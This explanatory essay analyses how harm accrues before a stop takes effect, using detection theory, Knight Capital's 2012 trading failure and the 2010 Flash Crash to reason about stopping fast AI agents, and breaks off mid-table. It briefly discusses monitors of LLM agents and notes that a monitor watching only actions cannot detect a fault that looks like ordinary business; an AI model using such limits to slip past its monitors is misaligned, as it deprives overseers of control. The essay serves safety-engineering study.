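# Harm that accrues before a stop takes effect: Knight Capital, market circuit breakers and fast AI agents

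## How harm builds up between a fault and its stop

When a program that trades shares or runs commands on a company's servers goes wrong, it can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it, because it acts in thousandths of a second while the people in charge need minutes to notice the fault, work out what it is and stop the program. On 1 August 2012, the order-routing software of Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. The same gap in speed now matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers themselves.

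Stock exchanges, internet companies and the builders of AI agents all rely to some degree on after-the-fact shutdown, in which they let a system act and stop it once it has begun to do harm. The alternative is a pre-action limit, such as a cap on order size, which blocks an action before it takes effect. How far shutdown can replace these limits depends on how long the stop takes and how quickly harm grows in the meantime.

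### The parts of a stop

Stop latency, written T, is the time from the first harmful action until the system has stopped acting. It is the sum of detection time, decision time and execution time. Detection time runs from the first harmful action until a person or a monitor detects that something is wrong. Decision time runs from detection until a person or a rule orders a stop. Execution time runs from that order until every part of the system has stopped acting. An automatic stop, which a preset rule triggers with no human choice at the time, cuts decision time to almost nothing but does not change the other two. One common kind is the circuit breaker, a rule that halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A kill switch disconnects a single participant or system, and either a person or a rule can trigger it.

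An outage at Google in June 2025 shows roughly how the time between a fault and its stop can divide. A policy change with blank fields made one of the company's cloud programs crash repeatedly in every region. According to Google's account, which its customer Ventrata reposted, engineers were working on the incident within 2 minutes. Within 10 minutes they had found the cause and were putting an off switch in place. The switch was ready at about 25 minutes, and its rollout was complete within 40. If the decision was made at 10 minutes, execution took about 30 of the 40 minutes, and an instant alarm would have saved at most 2.

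Safety engineers use much the same division but add a deadline. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, the time to detect a fault plus the time to react to it must be less than the time between the fault and the resulting hazard. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines the equivalent limit for process plants as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Both definitions assume a delay between the fault and the hazard. When a valve sticks, for example, the pressure takes a while to reach a dangerous level. A program that sends a wrong order or deletes the wrong file has no such delay, because its first faulty action is already harmful. The stop therefore cannot come before the harm starts, and the remaining question is how much harm each further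 minute adds.

### Three shapes of harm

Total harm H is the sum of what happens before the stop and what happens after it:

H = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt + U

Here r(t) is the harm rate at time t while the fault runs, measured in dollars, trades, records or actions per unit of time. The integral gives the total harm from the first harmful action to the stop. U is the harm that comes after the stop, made up of the cost of unwinding what the system did and any damage the stop itself does.

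If we ignore U for now, the benefit of cutting T from 45 minutes to 30 depends almost entirely on the shape of r(t).

| Harm rate | Harm if T = 45 min | Harm if T = 30 min | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, $1,000 a minute | $45,000 | $30,000 | 33% |
| $1,000 a minute at first, doubling every 5 minutes | about $3.69 million | about $454,000 | 88% |
| One irreversible action at the start, costing $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | none |

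If harm accrues at a constant rate, cutting latency by a third cuts total harm by a third. If the rate starts at $1,000 a minute and doubles every five minutes, total harm after T minutes is 1,000 × (5/ln 2) × (2^(T/5) − 1) dollars. The last bracketed term is 511 at 45 minutes and 63 at 30, so the shorter run does about 12% of the harm of the longer one. About half of the total harm occurs in the final five minutes. Shortening any part of the latency makes the run end sooner, which removes the minutes when harm is accruing fastest.

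An irreversible action does all of its harm at time zero, before any monitor can detect it. Only a limit applied before the action could reduce that harm, because shortening T, the time between the fault and the stop, from 45 minutes to one second would make no difference.

Real faults seldom keep doubling for long, because they run out of things to damage. The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003, a program that copied itself from one Microsoft database server to the next, is a well-measured example. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put its early doubling time at 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000, roughly the number investigators later counted, in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team's longer account, reports that the worm reached its full rate of more than 55 million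 probes per second after about three minutes, when networks began to run short of capacity. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines.

Network administrators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. The blocks relieved congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The number of machines infected by Code Red, an earlier worm, doubled every 37 minutes, so a response within an hour would have come before the second doubling. Slammer's infections initially doubled seven times a minute. The speed of a stop is therefore best measured by how many doublings occur before it takes effect, and whether it can still prevent any harm by then.

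### Harm after the stop, and harm that someone can undo

U is easy to forget because the emergency seems to be over by then. Google's off switch worked, but when programs restarted in some of the larger regions, they all called on the same database at once and overloaded it. The block on Slammer had few side effects, but Moore and colleagues put this down to luck, because the worm travelled through a network port with little other critical use. They judged that if it had used the ports that carry web pages or look up internet addresses, filtering could have done more harm than the worm.

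Both stopping and waiting can therefore add to U. If a trading program buys shares by mistake, its owner still holds them after it stops, and the longer it ran, the more there are to sell. A stop is worth ordering when it prevents more harm than it causes, but the person deciding has to guess the harm rate over the next few minutes, often without knowing what the fault is.

Whether harm can be reversed affects the total loss more than speed does. If a company restores a deleted database from a backup, it loses only the time spent on the restoration and the entries made since the last copy. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system that applies this idea to agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its monitors raise an alarm partway through a task, and the agent then returns to a saved checkpoint before it delivers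 an answer. A late alarm mainly wastes some work, provided that returning to the checkpoint undoes everything the agent did. It can't undo a payment to a stranger or remove a copy of confidential data from someone else's computer.

Most harm falls between these extremes and can be reversed until some deadline. A bank can recall some payments for a few hours, and an administrator can recover a deleted file until the system overwrites the disk space. In such cases, r(t) matters less than whether both the stop and the repair happen before the deadline.

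### Why detection takes time

A monitor that raised the alarm at the first odd action would also raise it at every odd but harmless one, and each false stop (a stop when nothing was wrong) incurs U while preventing no harm. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, call such a monitor "trigger-happy". A monitor strict enough never to raise a false alarm leaves a long delay between the fault and the alarm.

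*Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) works out how good the compromise can be. A monitor receives a stream of observations, such as the number of orders a program sends each second. These numbers follow one probability distribution until a fault begins, at some unknown moment, and another afterwards. For each observation, the monitor computes the logarithm of how many times likelier that number is under the fault than under normal running. These logarithms average below zero before the fault and above zero once it has begun. The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") rule, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total of them, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises the alarm when it passes a threshold.

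Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no rule can do appreciably better than this one in the worst case, and that its average delay there is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

where γ is the mean number of observations between false alarms, and I is the average information that each observation carries once the fault has begun, in nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). The reasoning behind the formula is simple enough. To keep false alarms down to one in γ observations, the monitor must gather ln(γ) nats of evidence before it fires, and the evidence arrives at I nats a time.

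At 0.1 nats per observation and one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the delay is about ln(10,000)/0.1, or 92 observations. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/0.1, or 23 more. With one observation per second, one false alarm per 10,000 observations means a false stop about every three hours, which few businesses would tolerate. Limiting false stops to one a year requires a γ of about 31.5 million and a delay of 173 seconds. False stops become about 3,000 times rarer, while the delay less than doubles. A firm that runs 1,000 agents, each with its own monitor, must add 69 observations to each delay if it wants no more false stops across the fleet than it would accept from one agent.

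When each observation carries 0.01 nats of information instead of 0.1, detection takes about 921 observations instead of 92. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), which also states Lorden's formula, notes that the information is zero only when the faulty and normal distributions are identical. The delay is then infinite, so a monitor that watches only a system's actions cannot detect a fault whose actions look exactly like ordinary business.

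The delay also depends on how often the monitor checks for a fault. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to AI agents in finance and adds a term for checks at fixed intervals. On average, the fault begins halfway between two checks, which adds half an interval to the delay, and the rest of the delay grows in proportion to the interval. If the monitor in the example checked once a minute, and each check were no more informative than before, its delay would grow from 92 seconds to 92 minutes.

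All this is a lower bound on detection delay, and it generously assumes that observations are independent and that the monitor knows both distributions in advance. Lorden's criterion, however, is pessimistic, because it takes the worst moment for the change and the worst run of data beforehand, as the review *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains. The independence assumption is the smaller concern, since T. L. Lai extended the lower bound in 1998 to many kinds of dependent data, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount. It is a bigger problem to assume that the monitor knows the faulty distribution, because nobody has a record of a fault that has never happened. Some statistical methods don't need that knowledge, including those in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), and the agent monitors with the checkpoints learn from healthy runs alone,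 but not knowing the fault cannot make detection faster.

Practical detectors can take much longer than the theoretical minimum to raise an alarm. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model emits between the start of a made-up claim and the alarm. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because Itkin computed the minimum from a simplified statistical model that he considers wrong for these data.

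*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same trade-off in groups of AI agents that learn to work together. Lowering one detector setting led to earlier alarms after a change, but also to substantially more false alarms before any change.

### The market terms

The longest record of fast automated harm comes from financial markets, so this section uses some trading terms. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated amount of a security, such as a share. An execution is a resulting trade, and one large order may produce many of them. This meaning is unrelated to the execution time of a stop. A trader's position is what it holds or has sold without owning. A trader who holds shares is long and loses money when the price falls. A trader who has sold shares it does not own is short and loses money when the price rises.

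A broker passes customers' orders to the market. A market maker stands ready to buy and sell a particular stock continuously at a publicly quoted price, according to the SEC's *Market Maker*. Other traders rely on that price, and when market makers withdraw, even a modest order can move the market a long way. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Futures on a share index let traders take a position on the whole market in one transaction. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of securities whose own shares trade on an exchange, normally at a price close to the basket's value.

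In a trading halt, an exchange suspends trading in one security or in all of them. A halt can last from a few seconds, like the five-second pause in a futures market in 2010, to the rest of the day. American shares also have price bands. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes this "Limit Up-Limit Down" mechanism, which the SEC approved in May 2012 to prevent trades in a share after a large, sudden price move.

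Exchanges can also cancel trades after the fact, which makes a limited amount of market harm reversible. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, applies its own version of the rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, to trades made off the exchanges. An officer may void a trade whose price is too far from the last one before it, and should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade. For trades in normal hours that qualify for review, the basic threshold is 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% up to $50 and 3% above that. Most trades in normal hours no longer qualify, because the price bands are supposed to prevent such prices. IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule* has the same exclusion for trades on that exchange. In the crash of 6 May 2010, before the bands existed, the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price.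 An SEC notice describes the process they used as not sufficiently clear to those involved.

Whether a trade can be cancelled usually depends on its price, so a mistaken trade at an ordinary price normally stands. If a runaway program buys millions of shares close to the market price, its owner is left with the shares and has to sell them for whatever buyers will pay.

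## Knight Capital, 2012: forty-five minutes without an automatic stop

In 2011 and 2012 Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares, for itself and for customers, according to the SEC. Its order router SMARS accounted for about 1% or more of the national total. From the opening bell on 1 August 2012 until about 10:15, SMARS bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and Knight had no rule that would stop it without a human decision.

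Most of what outsiders know about that morning comes from the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The order does not name the person who stopped the router or give the time of the stop.

### How the router lost count

SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform. It split them into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other venues, depending on how many shares were available at each. A router like this has to track how many shares the child orders have bought or sold, so that it stops sending them once the parent order is filled.

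Power Peg, an old feature of SMARS, used a function to keep a running count of the shares traded. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an incoming order) could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could still send child orders but no longer had a working count to stop them.

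The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to open a scheme for small investors' orders, the Retail Liquidity Program, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and Knight reused Power Peg's flag, so a "yes" would now switch on the new code. This was safe only if all eight SMARS servers had the new code. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed the eighth server. Nobody noticed, and no written procedure required a second technician to check the work.

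The first sign of trouble was a series of e-mails that a Knight system began sending at about 8:01, as SMARS processed customer orders for trading before the 9:30 open. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled", and a group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they came in. Anyone who had read and understood the first one would have had about 89 minutes to fix the server before the fault did any harm.

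At 9:30 the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, each flagged order activated Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders and kept sending them after the parent order was filled. Another part of Knight's order system registered that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

Knight checked orders for errors too early in the chain to catch the fault. Its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling customers' orders internally all had controls, but the 212 parent orders were genuine and small, so they passed. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, which would have exposed the fault almost at once. One limit did apply to child orders. It capped their price at 9.5% beyond the best quote in the market when the parent order arrived, but it did not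 restrict the number of orders, which was where the fault lay. The cap also exempted orders that, like these 212, came in before the open and were meant for the opening auction.

### The position and the loss

The router made 4 million executions, roughly 19,000 for each parent order, and traded 397 million shares, about 100 per execution. Knight ended with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. These add up to a gross position of $6.65 billion, more than four times the stockholders' equity it had reported the previous September.

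Knight's trades also affected other traders, some of whom got worse prices than they would have otherwise, while others got better ones. The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Accounts of the episode give the loss as either $440 million or more than $460 million. The lower figure is a first estimate. On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the entire position at a pre-tax loss of approximately $440 million. In its third-quarter results that October, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported trading losses of $457.6 million and professional fees of $3.5 million, a total of $461.1 million. The SEC's figure of over $460 million appears to be this total, although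 its order attributes the whole sum to the unwanted positions. By either figure, Knight lost more in 45 minutes than its revenue for the third quarter of 2011, which was $397.4 million.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. Each second, on average, the router made about 1,480 executions and added $2.5 million to the gross position. The final loss was 6.9% of that position. The per-minute figure is partly an accounting convenience, because Knight realised the loss when it unwound the position. No published source separates what Knight had already lost by 10:15 from what it lost in the unwinding afterwards.

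The averages also don't show how steeply trading rose. In *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced compared that morning's NYSE volume with the average of the previous seven days. Trading in all stocks was 12% above the average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The excess peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater, and trading was nearly back to normal by 10:15. These figures include everyone's trades, so they measure Knight's router only indirectly.

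The fault would explain such a climb. A parent order that reached Power Peg never finished, so each new one would have added another stream of child orders to those already running. If that happened, the rate of harm rose with the number of parent orders caught, and a minute of delay at 9:50 cost Knight far more than a minute at 9:31.

### Where the time went

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | First of 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg |
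| 9:30 | Market opens and the faulty orders begin; senior staff see a position building up |
| About 9:35 | NYSE officials telephone Knight |
| Not public | Staff remove the new code from the seven good servers |
| 9:58 | Excess trading volume peaks |
| About 10:15 | Knight has stopped sending the orders |

Detection took five minutes at most. Senior Knight staff saw a large volume of positions building up at the open, according to the SEC. Officials from the NYSE trading floor called Knight at about 9:35 to ask about unusual swings in dozens of stocks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Some Knight employees also noticed the erratic orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to their managers, employees told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues anonymously.

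The staff knew that something was wrong, but not how bad it was or where it came from. PMON, their main risk-monitoring tool, displayed positions only after the trades had gone through. It had no automated alerts and did not display account limits, so viewers had to know them by heart. It also fell behind when volume was high, as it was that morning, and its reports became inaccurate. The account that was filling up held positions from several sources, which made it hard to trace them to SMARS. Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* reports that staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause.

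Without a procedure for an incident of this kind, Knight's technology staff tried to find and repair the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market and sending orders. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

One of these repairs made things worse. Staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a sensible guess, since the trouble had begun on the new code's first day and going back to the last working version is a standard remedy. But the old version included Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag that activated it, so the seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The volume peak at 9:58 is consistent with the removal happening shortly before, though no published account gives the time.

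Undoing a change fixes a problem only if staff have correctly identified which change caused it. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have stopped its orders whatever the cause was.

Knight had a reason to hesitate. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) explains that other fast traders can stop trading as soon as they sense trouble, whereas market makers have to stay open for business unless there is a major error. This might explain a delay of a few minutes, but probably not forty, because millions of unwanted orders are a major error by any standard. Knight gave up much of that business the same morning anyway, when it told its market-making clients to send their orders for listed shares elsewhere, as Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) reports.

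It is still unclear who ordered the stop. According to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, the exchange decided to cut Knight off after several telephone calls. The SEC's order states that Knight itself stopped sending orders and does not mention that the exchange cut it off. Both accounts may be true if Knight's orders ended because the exchange stopped accepting them. Two days later, employees told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that the firm had not explained the delay even to its own staff.

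Decision and execution together therefore took about 40 of the 45 minutes, but nobody outside Knight can say exactly when the decision ended and execution began. Securities professionals told Bloomberg News that a firm can typically disable a trading program instantly, which would make nearly all of that time decision time. But trading volume declined between 9:58 and 10:15, so Knight may have shut the router down in stages, in which case execution took up to 17 minutes.

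An ordinary kill switch, used by a person five minutes after the fault began, could have prevented most of Knight's loss. If someone had disconnected SMARS at 9:35, when the exchange called, Knight would have lost about $51 million, or 89% less than it did, assuming that harm accrued at a constant rate. The volume figures are closer to a rate that rose steadily until 9:58 and then fell steadily to nothing by 10:15. In that case, only about 2% of the harm, or roughly $9 million, had accrued by 9:35.

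### The $2 million limit that blocked nothing

That morning, shares built up in Knight's 33 Account, a temporary holding account. Among other things, it held shares from executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Once a parent order was full, every further execution by Power Peg was unmatched in this way. Knight had set a gross position limit of $2 million on the account, but the limit was only a guide for staff, and exceeding it did not block any orders.

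If Knight had tied the account's $2 million limit to order entry, SMARS would have stopped sending orders when the account reached that limit, after about 0.8 seconds at the average rate at which the position grew. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $140,000 instead of $460 million.

That figure rests on averages, and the router started slowly. But a slow start changes when the limit takes effect much more than it changes the loss. If SMARS had begun at a twentieth of its average rate, the account would have taken 16 seconds to reach its limit and would still have held $2 million of shares. The loss ratio is a weaker assumption because it comes from a hurried sale of billions of dollars' worth of shares, after the router had moved many of the prices. A firm can usually sell $2 million of shares without moving prices much, so $140,000 is more likely too high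 than too low.

Child orders that had already been sent are a more serious problem. If only completed trades count towards a limit, orders still on their way to an exchange when the limit is reached can execute and push the position past it. One extra second at the average rate would add $2.5 million to the position and $170,000 to the loss, so the overshoot could easily be larger than the limit. The remedy is to count each order against the limit when it is sent, as if it had already led to a trade. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups did not count orders this way, and the SEC criticised them for it.

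Such a limit would also need an up-to-date count. If Knight had relied on PMON's figures and they had been a minute behind, the router would have added another $148 million of shares at the average rate, at a cost of about $10 million. A minute's lag at the peak would have cost more, and the actual lag is not public. A counter inside SMARS would have avoided the lag. It could also have worked without a dollar limit by comparing the shares already traded with the size of the parent order, as the function Knight moved in 2005 used to do.

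The cost of false stops is harder to estimate. Knight's market makers traded an average of $19.9 billion of American shares a day in the first nine months of 2012, by its own figures, or about $850,000 a second. A $2 million limit on all of that trading would have been unworkable. The limit was more reasonable on the 33 Account, because shares that match no order should be rare in a healthy system. In terms of Lorden's formula, each observation of such an account carries a lot of information about a fault, so a monitor can react quickly without raising many false alarms. But the account also held other kinds of position, and there is no public record of how often it passed $2 million on an ordinary day.

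Knight could have made the limit much looser and still avoided nearly all of the loss:

| Limit on gross position | Time to reach it at the average rate | Loss at 6.9% of position |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |

A limit a hundred times higher than the one Knight had chosen would have prevented 97% of the loss. Unmatched shares worth $200 million would probably rarely pile up in a holding account on an ordinary morning. A false stop would also have done less harm than it might seem, as long as it affected only SMARS, because customers could send their orders elsewhere. The chief executive of the brokerage TD Ameritrade described Knight that week as "one of many order routing destinations for us".

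Knight had used automatic stops elsewhere. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly went on using data from a weekend test when trading resumed on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that system to stop quoting prices as soon as a single trade went through. The SEC faulted the firm for guarding against only that problem and not asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC also noted in 2013 that Knight automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group when they exceeded a loss limit, but SMARS had no comparable stop.

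Two months after the incident, the SEC held a public discussion of such controls. Technology experts from brokers and exchanges generally supported kill switches but warned regulators against letting them trigger too easily, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012). Markets Media describes one proposal for a switch at the exchange that would halt a broker whose trading volume exceeded a preset threshold. SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* records that the panellists wanted several layers of thresholds, as well as time for communication and explanation before a switch triggered.

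It is reasonable to want a pause for explanation before a switch disconnects an entire broker, since a false stop would cut off all of that broker's customers. But Knight and the NYSE had that conversation over several telephone calls on 1 August, while the router lost an average of $10 million a minute. A limit on one router's output does not need such a pause.

### Why trading halts did not end it

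The exchanges had automatic stops by then, but these responded to prices. After the crash of May 2010, new rules required all exchanges to halt a stock for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes, as FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* reported when the rules took effect. The halts at first covered only the S&P 500, an index of large companies. They later covered the Russell 1000 and some exchange-traded funds, and an SEC order (2011) dealt with extending them to further stocks, which had a separate trigger.

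The halts did not operate for the first 15 minutes of the trading day, until 9:45, which was a third of the way into the episode. Some of the wildest price moves happened before then. Shares in the tyre maker Goodyear rose more than 10% in the minutes after the open, and Level 3 Communications shares fell 15%, before the swings narrowed a few minutes later, according to Bloomberg data that New Hampshire Public Radio quoted.

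After 9:45 the halts worked as designed. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, credited them with halting individual stocks and helping to limit the damage (quoted in CMS's *SEC*, 2012). But when one stock was halted, SMARS could still trade the other 153, and it could trade the halted one again after five minutes. In most of the stocks, Knight could also build up a position without moving the price enough to trigger a halt. The SEC counted only 37 stocks in which Knight dominated trading and the price moved by more than 10%, and it measured those moves over the whole 45 minutes rather than the five-minute window used to trigger a halt.

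The market was never close to a market-wide halt. The S&P 500 ended the day down only 0.3%, Daily Maverick reported. Knight's purchases and short sales were of similar size, so their effects on the index probably mostly cancelled out. The price bands the SEC had approved in May were not due to start until the following February, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*. The bands would have blocked the most extreme trades, but SMARS could have kept trading at prices inside them.

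### Cancelled trades, sold positions and a rescue

The NYSE found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). The cancelled trades were at least 30% above or below the stock's opening price. All other trades stood, including mistaken ones at prices 10% or 20% away from the opening price.

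Knight asked the SEC for relief on more of the trades, and the SEC refused. Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, accepted the decision but told CNBC that "we would have liked to see more flexibility", according to the Associated Press report in Lincoln Daily News (2012). Schapiro said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from one firm's technology mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

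Joyce was right that the trades were errors, but cancelling them would have been unfair to counterparties who had traded in good faith and perhaps already relied on the trades. The rules were also strict so that other traders would know in advance which trades would stand, which encouraged them to keep trading while one firm's system malfunctioned. After the crash of May 2010, according to Bloomberg News, market makers had complained that confusion over this kept them from acting. For Knight, the rules made most of SMARS's trades irreversible as soon as they happened.

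That left Knight with billions of dollars' worth of shares to sell and others to buy back. It had closed the entire position by 2 August. People interviewed by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues said Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's accumulated shares at a discount. The discount was part of the cost of unwinding the position.

The loss nearly destroyed the firm. Some customers stopped sending it orders, and Knight acknowledged in its next quarterly filing that there had been substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) reproduces the filing. On 6 August a group of investors led by the investment bank Jefferies put in $400 million in return for preferred stock. They could convert this stock into about 267 million ordinary shares, roughly 73% of the company, at $1.50 each. Knight's shares had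 closed at $10.33 on the day before the incident and were at $2.84 by mid-August. One of the investors, the trading firm Getco, later bought the whole company for $1.4 billion.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, slightly more than the router had lost in an average minute. The case was the first the SEC had brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have limits that block mistaken or excessive orders before they reach the market (SEC, 2013). City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* reported that the merged company's chief executive, Daniel Coleman, told clients it had since added automated alerts, an emergency response centre and controls that shut down trading when it crosses preset thresholds.

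## The Flash Crash, 2010: a five-second automatic pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, two years before Knight's router failed, share prices dropped by 5% to 6% in four and a half minutes, one of the fastest falls in the history of American markets. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had programmed its computers to suspend trading when a certain kind of price slide began. At 2:45:28 p.m. they suspended it for five seconds in the market where much of the selling had started, and prices there soon began to rise. No person could have matched the timing of the pause. But it applied to only one market, and individual shares kept collapsing for much of the next 15 minutes.

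### A program that sold faster as trading grew

The market trades the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed.

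Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the day in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

Tying sales to volume normally protects a seller, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But a single contract can change hands many times in a minute without anyone wanting to keep it, and each trade adds to volume. Suppose the program sells one contract and fast traders then resell it k times within the minute. That makes k + 1 trades, so the program sells another 0.09 × (k + 1) contracts in the next minute. If k is 1, that is 0.18 of a contract, and the effect soon dies away. If k is a little over 10, each sale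 leads to at least one more, and the selling sustains itself. The program also sold faster when unrelated trading grew, because the formula counted every trade.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, longer-term sellers had sold about 80,000 net since 2:32, and longer-term buyers had bought about 50,000. Both figures were at least ten times the level of the previous three days. Arbitrageurs took some of the difference, buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, took some of the rest but would not hold it for long.

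The staff report found that these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, passing many of them back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that all short-term intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so these traders must have passed most of the 27,000 straight on to someone else. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

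| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts |
| 2:41 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade 27,000 contracts and the price falls 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | CME's computers pause the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares have largely recovered |
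| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop |

### What Stop Logic tests

Stop Logic, the feature that paused the E-mini, guards against a cascade of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, or to buy once it rises to one. Investors use stop orders to limit their losses. When the price falls to the first of these levels, the order becomes an immediate sale, which may push the price down to the next level and trigger another order. If few buyers are waiting, the price can fall a long way in a few thousandths of a second.

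CME's computers check whether the stop orders about to execute would move the price outside a preset range. For the E-mini, the range was six index points in either direction, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. If the orders would move the price further than that, trading pauses for five seconds.

The final drop in price fits this rule closely. Durkin, then CME's chief operating officer, said in a speech a year later, *Flash Crash Conference*, that the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds. It fell the last six points in five milliseconds, as about 400 contracts were sold to fill stop orders. The gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, which had been a quarter of a point for most of that hour, widened to 6.5 points, and Stop Logic fired at that moment.

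Stop Logic had not triggered earlier because it does not measure how far the market has already fallen. A 5% drop over several minutes can occur without triggering a pause if no single cascade goes too far. Stop Logic is partly a pre-action limit because it blocks the next sales in a cascade before they take place, but it was an after-the-fact stop for the fall up to that point.

During the five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with the same kind of auction it holds at the start of each day, which sets one starting price from the waiting orders. So buyers had time to respond to the low price before anyone could sell at a lower one. The E-mini reopened three-quarters of a point higher, Durkin said, and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

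### How long a person would have needed

The fall became much faster as it went on. The point figures in the first two rows below are converted from percentages, using an index level of roughly 1,100. Index points are only a rough proxy for harm, because when someone sells at too low a price, the buyer gains.

| Period before the pause | Fall | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4.5 minutes | about 55 points | 0.2 points a second |
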